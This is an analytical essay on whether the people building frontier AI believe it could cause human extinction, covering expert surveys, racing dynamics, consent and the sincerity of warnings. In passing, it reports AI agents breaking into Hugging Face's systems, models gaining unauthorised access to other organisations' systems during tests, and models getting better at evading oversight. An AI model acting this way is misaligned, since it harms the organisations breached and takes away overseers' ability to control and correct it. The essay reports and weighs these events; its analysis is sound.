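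Here too, the catastrophe is defined as something less severe than the extinction in the portrayal. The panel considered one that kills 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, which would leave more than seven billion alive. A ratio also doesn't show how large the danger is, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and one from 10% to 50% are both fivefold.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a far lower threshold still. It reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive wave of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anybody. The finding could easily become a new slogan that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, which people would probably take to mean extinction.

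The same experts thought that the people most exposed to harm were spread across users and the general public, and that responsibility lay mainly with frontier labs and those who govern them. This bears on the portrayal's claim about consent.

### Whether they want to slow down

Believing in a danger is one thing, and wanting less of what causes it is another. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

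| What they would prefer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Speed up a lot | 15.6% |
| Speed up a little | 22.8% |
| Keep today's pace | 26.9% |
| Slow down a little | 29.9% |
| Slow down a lot | 4.8% |

About 35% of respondents preferred slower AI progress and 38% preferred faster. A much larger share, 70%, thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. More than half (55%) said that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

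Three years later, on 7 November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. On its face, that is a large rise from 35%.

Some of the rise could come from a change in the question. The 2023 question covered all AI progress, and "stopped" wasn't one of the options. A researcher who builds software to read X-rays might want that work to go faster but want OpenAI to slow down. That researcher could have chosen "current speed" as a compromise in 2023 and voted to slow the frontier in 2026 without having changed their mind. The difference would also count as a trend only if the two surveys reached similar kinds of people.

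Still, a real change of opinion would be unsurprising, because both surveys took place when the technology was much weaker. Tech Brew pointed out that the London survey was done before reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and the 2023 survey is older still.

In the summer before Coxon resigned, many employees of frontier labs signed a more limited request, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. It doesn't call for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready if a slowdown "ever becomes necessary".

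The signatories explain in the letter that they continue their work because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter comes much closer to the portrayal than the surveys do, because these people build the technology and say in public that it might escape control. The number of signatures shows that the worry is common enough inside the labs to be respectable, and the signatories include senior people such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But because they chose to sign, the letter can't show what share of all lab employees agree.

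### Frontier-lab staff and academics

The large surveys can't fill that gap. Grace and colleagues compared academics with people in industry, and both groups gave a median probability of 5% to extinction or disempowerment. People in industry were slightly more hopeful about the long run, giving a median of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics. But "industry" includes anyone at any company, so someone who improves a supermarket's delivery routes is counted in the same group as someone who trains models at OpenAI.

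The opinions of frontier-lab staff have little effect on such results. Suppose 100 of the 2,704 people who answered the question about long-run outcomes worked at frontier labs, and each gave an extremely bad outcome a 50% chance. If all 100 had said 0% instead, 54% of respondents would still have given it at least a 5% chance, and the median would still have been 5%.

The limited evidence suggests that lab researchers take the most extreme possibilities more seriously than academics do. In the 25 interviews, academics were more sceptical than lab researchers that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. Academics may also doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range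 of human abilities. Researchers who doubt that scaling will work are unlikely to join a company whose whole plan depends on it.

Named researchers at companies trying to build the technology they worry about also give higher figures than the survey median. In September 2026 Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Hubinger gave a similar figure for the next decade alone. Neither figure would have been unusual in 2023, when about four in ten survey respondents gave at least 10%.

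Lab staff may be more worried because they see unreleased models, or because the labs attract people who already expect superintelligence soon and then surround them with colleagues who agree. Only the first explanation is a reason for outsiders to give the staff's fears extra weight.

Of the four groups that make up "the builders", safety researchers at frontier labs best fit the claim that builders believe AI could cause human extinction. Several have said so under their own names and given probabilities, and their jobs exist because of this concern. Executives of those labs also fit the claim, judging by their public record. Amodei and Musk have given substantial probabilities, and Altman and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

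The views of the labs' other staff are the hardest to judge. More than a thousand lab employees, whatever their jobs, have said that AI might outpace human control, but Coxon, who worked among the people who train the models, thought that many at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake. The claim that "the people building AI" believe it may kill everyone is a guess about most of this group.

Academic and applied researchers fit the portrayal least well, although its most famous number comes from surveys of them. Most of them see some chance of an extremely bad outcome, usually a small one, and few count extinction as their main worry. Most are also not building the kind of AI that worries them. For example, a professor might give superintelligence a 5% chance of ending humanity but spend her week teaching a computer to find tumours. It would be unfair to say that she is building something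 she believes may kill everyone.

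## Why people who fear AI keep building it

People at frontier labs who fear AI give several reasons for staying in their jobs. The most important is that somebody less careful would otherwise build the technology. That can be a good reason for one person to stay, but it is a much weaker justification for what the labs do together, and it doesn't address the complaint that the public never agreed to the risk.

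### The reasons insiders give

Coxon, who used to work at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks many people at OpenAI haven't taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff are "locked in a race to get there first" (CTech, *Gambling with our lives*). Staff who have never thought seriously about extinction aren't knowingly risking it, though they may be careless.

In his reply to Coxon, Samuel Marks gave two reasons why companies keep building: commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, Nolan reports. Commercial pressure is close to the motive that critics allege. Fear of worse competitors is a moral defence, and Anthropic's founders started the company because of it. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* presents their argument that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded labs reach the frontier, so those labs have to stay there, where they can compete on safety and push rivals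 to raise their standards. But Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

Safety researchers also want access to the strongest models, and some of their work is only possible inside a lab. Carlsmith, for example, spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where his research included AI systems that seek power. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, goes further, arguing that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic both hope this will work. Access to the best existing model is a good reason to work at a lab, but a weaker reason for the lab to build an even better one, because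 the new model brings new dangers as well as help.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has had hour-long, off-the-record conversations with frontier-lab researchers about their views on AI. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, she said their motives vary. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity. Some are techno-determinists, who think the technology is coming whatever anyone does. Others want to secure their own future because they fear that AI will leave most people in a "permanent underclass". When Sun asked what an ordinary 17-year-old should do to prepare, almost all had no idea.

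The fear of joining an underclass is the least flattering of these motives, since researchers who work at a lab to protect themselves from mass unemployment are helping to cause it for everyone else. Few people would admit to this motive on the record, which makes Sun's method valuable. But she doesn't name the researchers, some of whom were her friends, and her interviews can't show how common each motive is.

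Sun also met a few people who don't mind if humans lose control, or would prefer it. One told her at a conference that he was more worried that "the monkeys" (humans) "are still running the show". People like him support the loss of control that their colleagues fear, though not necessarily anyone's death. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs.

Other insiders feel that nothing they do will matter. Truthdig quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who called worrying about when human-level AI will arrive "idle anxiety, outside your control". *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a joint walkout, suggests that worried researchers stay at work partly because they feel powerless. Some also believe their own work isn't the dangerous part.

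### The replacement argument

The point about less careful rivals applies to individuals as well as companies. In full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whether or not I help.
2. I would build it more safely than whoever replaced me.
3. Therefore, I lower the risk by staying.

Suppose Maya, a researcher at a frontier lab, thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone if she stays and a 10.1% chance if she leaves, because her replacement would be slightly less careful. With about eight billion people alive, that difference of 0.1 percentage points amounts to eight million expected deaths, so if she is right, resigning to keep her conscience clean would do enormous harm. She can therefore sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone and still have a good reason to keep building it.

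Maya surely overestimates her own importance. If 1,000 people at her lab each claimed to lower the risk by 0.1 points, and their effects simply added up, the risk without them would be an impossible 110%. But even a thousandth of her figure would mean 8,000 fewer expected deaths, so her argument holds even if she greatly exaggerates her effect. It fails only if her staying does nothing or makes things worse.

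The belief that powerful AI will be built regardless is popular among AI industry leaders. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei in effect commits himself to racing because he expects others to go ahead anyway.

Even if somebody is bound to build superintelligence eventually, one researcher can affect how soon it arrives. Suppose Maya is so good at training models that her work brings superintelligence closer and leaves less time to make it safe. If the lost time adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of extinction and her care removes 0.1, the risk is 10% if she stays and 9.9% if she leaves, so she should resign.

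The argument is therefore stronger for some jobs than for others. Hubinger, who does safety research, has a better claim to be lowering the risk than Coxon had in pretraining. But even safety research can speed up the race if it makes models reliable enough for companies to sell more of them.

AI builders can easily believe the second premise about themselves. The blogger Alberto gives it some support by dividing lab staff into those who build AI because they fear what would happen without them and those who build it because there is nothing they would rather do. If the first group left, Alberto argues, the second would rush ahead. But Alberto also points out that one company after another has relied on the same belief. In this telling, xAI's founders wanted to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic's founders wanted to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind. At most one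 of these companies can be the most careful, and each new one gave the others another reason to hurry.

Maya's calculation also leaves out how her resignation could affect other people's view of the danger. The walkout proposal suggests that the public may misjudge the danger because the people who know the technology best keep working on it. Coxon's departure clearly had an effect, since senators were discussing extinction within two days. But most resignations attract far less attention, so Maya can't count on hers doing the same.

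### When every lab reasons the same way

The replacement argument can lead to disaster even when both premises are true. Imagine three labs that want only to prevent extinction. Suppose that racing one another makes superintelligence more dangerous, because labs in a hurry test less. The risk might then depend on how many of them race:

| Labs racing | Labs holding back | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
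| 0 | 3 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 10.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 10% |

Each lab sees the other two racing and correctly calculates that joining them would lower the risk from 10.1% to 10%. So all three race, and the risk is 10% when it could have been 2%. Each lab can claim to have prevented eight million expected deaths, but together they have added 640 million. Each lab is right that somebody will build superintelligence whatever it does, but only because the other two reason the same way.

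Coxon makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. CTech reports that he wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". The three labs in the example can't have that confidence, because all of them would be better off in the first row of the table.

In the table, a lab that was sure the other two would hold back would do so as well, because racing alone would raise the risk from 2% to 5%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, and who each settle for a hare if they don't trust the others. Alberto compares the industry to a bleaker game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do. That comparison may fit labs that also want the profit or glory of arriving first.

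A lab that races only because it fears its rivals should welcome rules that bind everyone, while one that wants to win should resist them, so a lab's response to such rules is a test of its motive. So far the evidence is mixed. Pachocki has said he favours binding rules that might make all the companies slow down, according to Nolan. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, who accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can have honest objections to a particular bill, but if it fights audits that would also apply to its rivals, it is harder to believe that it races only because it fears them.

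OpenAI's development work is also mixed evidence. The company paused part of its work on frontier models after its AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. But Nolan reports that on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Nine days later, Pachocki wrote that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd".

### The proposal for a conditional walkout

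Even for a researcher who accepts all this, leaving alone might do no good or even raise the risk. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge so that nobody has to leave alone. Researchers would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. A website would publish a running total for each lab, under a label such as "Org. A", and would keep the signatories' names secret unless the pledge took effect.

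The idea of a voluntary pause comes partly from biologists who halted their work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature. AI researchers would find it harder to do the same. They could lose their jobs, and those on American H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find another employer to sponsor them. Staff at Chinese labs could face worse than unemployment. One commenter estimated that the labs with the least trustworthy safety practices were only two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join.

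The proposal is still a request for feedback, with no values for N and K. According to the proposal, even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. That is partly right, but a low count would be hard to interpret, since some researchers would refuse because they thought the risk acceptable and others because they needed the income.

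### The objection from consent

Another objection is that the builders have no right to take this risk, whether their work raises or lowers it. Tom, the chemist in Truthdig's comparison, may help to cure cancer, but his neighbour still calls the police. In another of the article's comparisons, the reader is in a car whose driver mentions having attached a bomb that might go off at the next pothole. Any passenger would demand to get out without first asking what the driver hoped to achieve. The article concludes that AI companies must either show that their systems are completely safe or stop trying to build them.

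Newport is just as angry, although he doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent. He thinks the Anthropic researchers have admitted to building what they believe is a weapon of mass destruction, which they probably can't keep from going off by accident. He believes the danger comes from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, and that Anthropic and OpenAI could drop these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue. But he wrongly adds that Hubinger and Marks declared "no interest in stopping". Neither says so in the posts he quotes, and Hubinger had already signed a request for tools to slow the field.

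Both writers rely on the principle that nobody may knowingly expose other people to a serious risk of death without their consent, and that the authorities should stop anyone who does. The principle applies even if Tom sincerely wants to cure cancer. On this view, the builders' motives affect how much we should blame them, but not whether the authorities should stop them.

Defenders can reply that everyone imposes some risk of death on strangers. A driver may hit a pedestrian who never agreed to the danger, yet few people think driving is wrong. But societies accept driving because the danger to any one pedestrian is tiny, pedestrians benefit from traffic too, and voters can change the rules. A 10% chance of killing everyone is far from tiny. Complete safety is still too strict a standard, because no car or medicine meets it, but even a much looser standard would stop a lab whose head of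 alignment science sees a risk above 10% and no plan for dealing with it.

Pointing to AI's benefits doesn't answer the objection either. Tom's neighbours might badly want a cure for cancer and still expect him to ask before he risked their lives for it.

A better reply is that Tom, unlike an AI company, has no rivals. If a clumsier chemist next door would try the same experiment as soon as the police took Tom away, the neighbours might be safer if Tom stayed. But the police can arrest both chemists. The replacement argument may excuse Tom, who can't stop his rival, but it gives the police no reason to leave the two alone. Similarly, it may excuse Maya, or even Anthropic, without giving governments a reason to let the race continue.

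The American government in effect makes the replacement argument about countries instead of labs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day Coxon resigned that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. The argument can fail for countries in the same way as for labs. Bessent assumes that China would refuse a verifiable agreement, but if each country races only because it expects the other to, both might prefer one.

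The defence that elected governments have agreed to the risk on the public's behalf would be more convincing if people had a realistic way to say no. Sun points out that most people know nobody at a lab or in AI policy, and thinks they protest against data centers because they feel they have no other way to have any influence. Lobbying weakens the defence further, because a company that helped block a law can't fairly treat the lack of that law as public consent. The claim that AI builders impose the risk on people who never agreed to it is therefore much harder to rebut than the claim that their motives are bad.

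### The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement that Hubinger signed, asks for what the three imaginary labs lack, a way for each to slow down without being the only one. A copy from 28 July 2026 lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, while another count found 1,171. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Not all of them build AI, since the list includes a recruiter and an account executive. Coxon and Amodei signed, as did roon, who had once dismissed worry about the arrival of human-level AI as idle.

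The signatories disagree about how dangerous the situation is. In the comments, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace isn't yet dangerous but could become so. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company "is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely.

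Most of the signatories tolerate the risk, since they still work for the companies whose technology worries them. This is particularly true of Clyde and Scholz, and less true of Hadfield, who expects the danger later, if at all. The signatories are unlikely to endorse the risk, since anyone who welcomed the loss of human control would have little reason to ask for tools that could prevent it.

Critics can fairly answer that the signatories gave up little, since the statement commits no company to slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause later. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, urged labs in his comment to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government gets involved. Coxon resigned six weeks after the date of the copy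 of the statement that includes his name.

### Paul Christiano at OpenAI

In the week Coxon resigned, Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. According to the foundation, he also sits on its Safety and Security Committee but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) is bleak for a new board member. He warns of a permanent loss of control and writes that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the danger is growing, since if the first year passes safely, the risk over the following two averages nearly 6% a year. He is joining because he thinks the risk could fall significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

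Christiano clearly believes in the danger, but his job is to oversee the people who build AI, so the claim that he builds it anyway doesn't fit him well. The replacement argument is also stronger for him than for Maya, because OpenAI would have carried on if he had turned the post down, and taking it doesn't make OpenAI's models more capable.

How much good he can do depends on the committee's powers. A commenter on his statement quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a model's release. Another objected that most of the danger comes from training models and running them inside the company, before any release.

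Some readers worried more about what OpenAI would gain from Christiano's appointment. One wrote that affiliation with the company had led safety researchers, including him, to "behave in low-integrity ways". Others asked about the agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021, which restricted criticism of the company. He had never discussed it publicly, and one of those who asked found his explanation reasonable. A respected critic on the board may also make OpenAI look safer than it is. To limit this effect, Christiano writes that his appointment is "not an endorsement or criticism" of its safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

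He tolerates the risk without endorsing it, and only in the weak sense that he lends his expertise and reputation to a company he considers off track. Whether he was right to join will depend largely on whether the committee ever blocks something OpenAI wants to do.

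## Whether the warnings are sincere

All these reasons for staying at a frontier lab assume that the people who give them really fear AI. In a rival portrayal, the builders don't believe that AI may kill everyone, and they talk about extinction to sell products, raise money or get regulation that suits them. The two portrayals can't both be true of the same person, because someone who thinks the danger is invented could be accused of lying but not of knowingly risking lives.

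### The marketing accusation

Nirit Weiss-Blatt made the accusation against Altman in April 2023, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, which quotes the journalist Brian Merchant's view that OpenAI was selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A technology that could end humanity must be extremely powerful.
2. People who think AI is extremely powerful will invest in it, buy it, or write rules for it that only the largest companies can meet.
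3. AI executives know this, and they warn about extinction when it helps them.
4. Therefore, their warnings are marketing and don't show what they believe.

The first two premises are plausible. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilization, "it can surely handle some work emails". In the week Coxon resigned, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked financial analysts about the warnings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger, if anything, helped the companies, since businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. He said of the publicity, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) But the investor Paul Kedrosky reported that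 some of his peers feared the talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the company.

The third premise needs evidence about the executives, and critics usually point to timing. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for IPOs within one fortnight in June. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply then came shortly before Anthropic's share sale.

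These coincidences are less suspicious than they look, because frontier labs nearly always have a funding round, share sale or major release coming up. If a lab has one every 60 days, and a critic is suspicious of any warning within two weeks before or after it, then 28 of every 60 days are covered. About 47% of warnings would look suspicious even if the lab chose their dates at random. To show that timing matters, a critic would need to find more warnings near these events than chance would produce, and nobody seems to have counted them.

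Companies have also exaggerated. Quanta Magazine (2026) looked at system cards, the documents in which labs describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. The card for OpenAI's GPT-4 told an alarming story about the model without mentioning the human prompts and interventions involved. Labs publish these cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that scary stories in them are "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission is good evidence that OpenAI made its product sound more independent than it was, but weaker evidence that its staff were not afraid of later models, because people also exaggerate dangers they believe in.

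### Statements that change with the audience

Sam Altman's own statements are the accusers' best evidence. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023, when he ran one of the world's most famous companies, he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." After somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports.

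Altman may have changed his mind as the technology developed, but a reader can fairly conclude that his public remarks are a poor guide to his beliefs. His remarks don't fit the marketing theory well, though. If fear attracts investors, he should have sounded more frightened as OpenAI needed more of their money, but for some years he sounded less frightened. A critic can answer that fear helped recruit idealists in 2015 and reassurance helped win customers later. That may be true of Altman, but if the theory counts both alarm and reassurance as marketing, neither can be used to test it.

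OpenAI's political spending is also hard to square with the theory. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs (American political spending groups) backed by Meta and OpenAI, among others, attack AI safety advocates as "doomers" who impede progress. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of such people for the attack on Altman's home. A company that relied on fear of extinction to sell its products would have little reason to support a campaign against the people spreading it. The super PACs themselves allege that regulation would favour Anthropic, which responds that all AI companies, including itself, need more scrutiny.

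Some leaders in the AI industry do not warn of extinction, though their companies would also have reason to if the warnings were good advertising. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) records that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called fears of extinction "complete B.S.", and that Meta's president of global affairs compared the discussion to a "moral panic". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that run most AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

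### What they said before, and what they gave up

The most common reply to the accusation of insincerity is that people feared AI before companies had AI products to sell. Goedecke notes that by 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers on how superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, and argues that people who spelled out their beliefs when AI was still science fiction have "earned the right to be treated as sincere". According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades. Krueger acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

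This history refutes the claim that AI companies invented the fear. It doesn't show that any particular executive shares it, since a company can adopt an old idea because it is useful. Judging that requires looking at each person's own record, and Altman's warning from February 2015 is better evidence about him than Yudkowsky's papers are. But Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) points out that fear of what DeepMind might build was part of the justification for founding OpenAI, so the fear helped the founders long before they had a product.

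Giving up money is harder to explain as salesmanship. Coxon told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If he had stayed two more months, his first shares would have vested by early November, shortly before Anthropic's stock began trading.

Such a sacrifice is informative because people who don't believe what they say are less likely to make it. Suppose one in five sincere objectors would give up shares like these, but only one in fifty people who just wanted attention. Someone who was undecided about Coxon before should then think him ten times as likely to be sincere as not. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Axios gives no value for the shares he lost. He also gained fame, which The Daily Wire held against him, and he still owns shares in OpenAI. Those could rise if people came to think AI more powerful, though accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility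 would be a strange way to try to raise their price.

Coxon's sacrifice is evidence only of his own sincerity, since the colleagues who agreed with him kept their jobs. The best evidence of their sincerity is what people say when no investor is listening. If the warnings were marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon alleged that they sound more frightened in private. Axios had also spoken with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, and found them "increasingly spooked". Those people may have been less candid with a reporter than with a friend, but they were at least not speaking to promote a share sale.

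### The warning in Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before they buy its shares. In it, the company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, unlike one on a podcast, so the document might seem a good test of whether the warnings are sincere.

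The risk factors in Anthropic's share filing are weak evidence that its warnings are sincere. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, explains that American companies have to disclose such risks when they sell shares. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include any danger that might later prompt a lawsuit, and little reason to leave out one that the executives privately think absurd. The length of the section doesn't show much either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, but the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and quantum computing is not widely seen as a threat to human survival.

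The specific admissions are stronger evidence of sincerity. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and that its models were getting better at evading oversight. It also wrote that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". A company might boast that its product is dangerously powerful in order to sell it, but would be unlikely to volunteer that it may be losing the ability to inspect that product.

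In a letter to investors in the same document, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely so that the world could enjoy what AI offers and "avoid its dangers", which makes the danger a reason to buy the shares. Investors paid $81.3 billion for them in November, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The warning didn't scare buyers away, but they may have been attracted by the company's very fast growth rather than by the warning.

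### Why believers do not bomb data centers

According to Goedecke, some people also disbelieve the researchers on the grounds that anyone who really thought AI might kill everyone would be bombing data centers instead of posting on Twitter. This objection assumes that believers expect violence to work and would think it right if it did, and that people generally act on their beliefs, however extreme the action.

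None of these assumptions is safe. Goedecke replies that nobody can bomb every data center in the world, and that many researchers think humanity needs an aligned superintelligence to survive in the long run. Platformer called the violence against Altman "morally wrong, and completely ineffectual", and a researcher could agree while still putting the risk of extinction at 10%. People also often fail to act on what they believe, as doctors who smoke do. Judging sincerity by willingness to use violence also gives absurd results. By that test, whoever threw the Molotov cocktail was sincere, but Coxon, who gave up his job and his shares, was not.

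A milder version of the objection is much stronger, namely that sincere believers might at least be expected to do things that are legal, useful and expensive. The replacement argument can explain why some of them keep their jobs, but not why they would keep all the money. A researcher who stays at a lab only to make AI safer could give most of a very large salary to safety work elsewhere. If few do, that suggests that they are less afraid than they say, or that they are about as selfish as everyone else, since many people who believe a modest donation would save a child's life don't make one either.

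### Belief, gain and truth

The argument over marketing conflates three questions: whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the speaker gains from it, and whether it is true. A smoke alarm seller may believe that house fires kill people, profit when customers believe it too, and be right. Proving that the seller profits doesn't show whether the seller is sincere or whether the warning is true.

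Several critics accept that the warnings are sincere. Writing in Jacobin, Richard Seymour calls them "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it, but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio likewise calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Both object that the warnings help sell AI, which could be true even if the people giving them are sincere.

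Seymour argues separately that the warnings are false. He thinks language models have no goals of their own, and that researchers mistake regular patterns in a model's output for intentions that could cause it to act against people. Newport also considers the belief genuine but mistaken, and blames an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. If either is right, the builders are sincere but wrong, and still reckless given what they believe.

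Judging a claim only by who gains from it can lead people to dismiss things that plainly happened. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some people on social media called the attack a marketing stunt. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton called this "ridiculous", since OpenAI had failed to notice for days that its models were attacking a partner, and law enforcement had become involved. Newton also disclosed being engaged to an Anthropic employee, so a reader using the same test would have to ignore Newton's account too, even though the break-in happened.

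People who accept the warnings can mistakenly treat the builders' sincerity as proof of danger. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity. Their sincerity is some evidence of danger, because they know the technology well, but they could still be wrong.

### Observations that would separate sincerity from marketing

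Some observations would help to settle the first question, because a sincere speaker and a cynical one would probably behave differently:

| What to look at | If the warning is sincere | If it is marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages that a court makes public | At least as worried as the public statements | Calmer, or amused by the public's alarm |
| A warning that would cost the company a sale | The speaker gives it anyway | The speaker keeps quiet |
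| Strict rules that cover the speaker's own company | Support, even when they delay a product | Support only for rules that hurt rivals more |
| Good news about safety | A lower estimate of the risk | The same estimate, or a new danger |
| The years after a share sale | Warnings continue | Warnings fade once the money has arrived |

Private messages would be the strongest evidence, since people don't usually write them to impress investors. The share-sale test is now possible for Anthropic, but a listed company's lawyers may ask frightened employees to say less, so silence could mean caution as easily as insincerity. Warnings that continued even when they lowered the share price would be much more convincing.

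### The charge against campaigners

Critics make a similar accusation against people who campaign about AI risk. Weiss-Blatt thinks they are worse than Altman, who at least has real products to promote, because "panic" is their product and source of income. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. If he is right, the marketing theory is less plausible, because talk of doom that puts consumers off is a poor way to sell them chatbots, though it might still impress investors.

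Safety groups pay online creators to cover AI risk. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since launching a digital media accelerator, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The British campaign group ControlAI pays for videos on established YouTube channels. One of these videos got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, requires creators to devote 60% of their output during that time to AI's effects on society, which can mean lost jobs as well as extinction.

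The groups discuss this spending openly. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says the public has a "massive awareness gap" and gets much of its information from creators. This openness is a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, but viewers can't learn from a published budget who paid for a particular video and need a clear label on the video itself.

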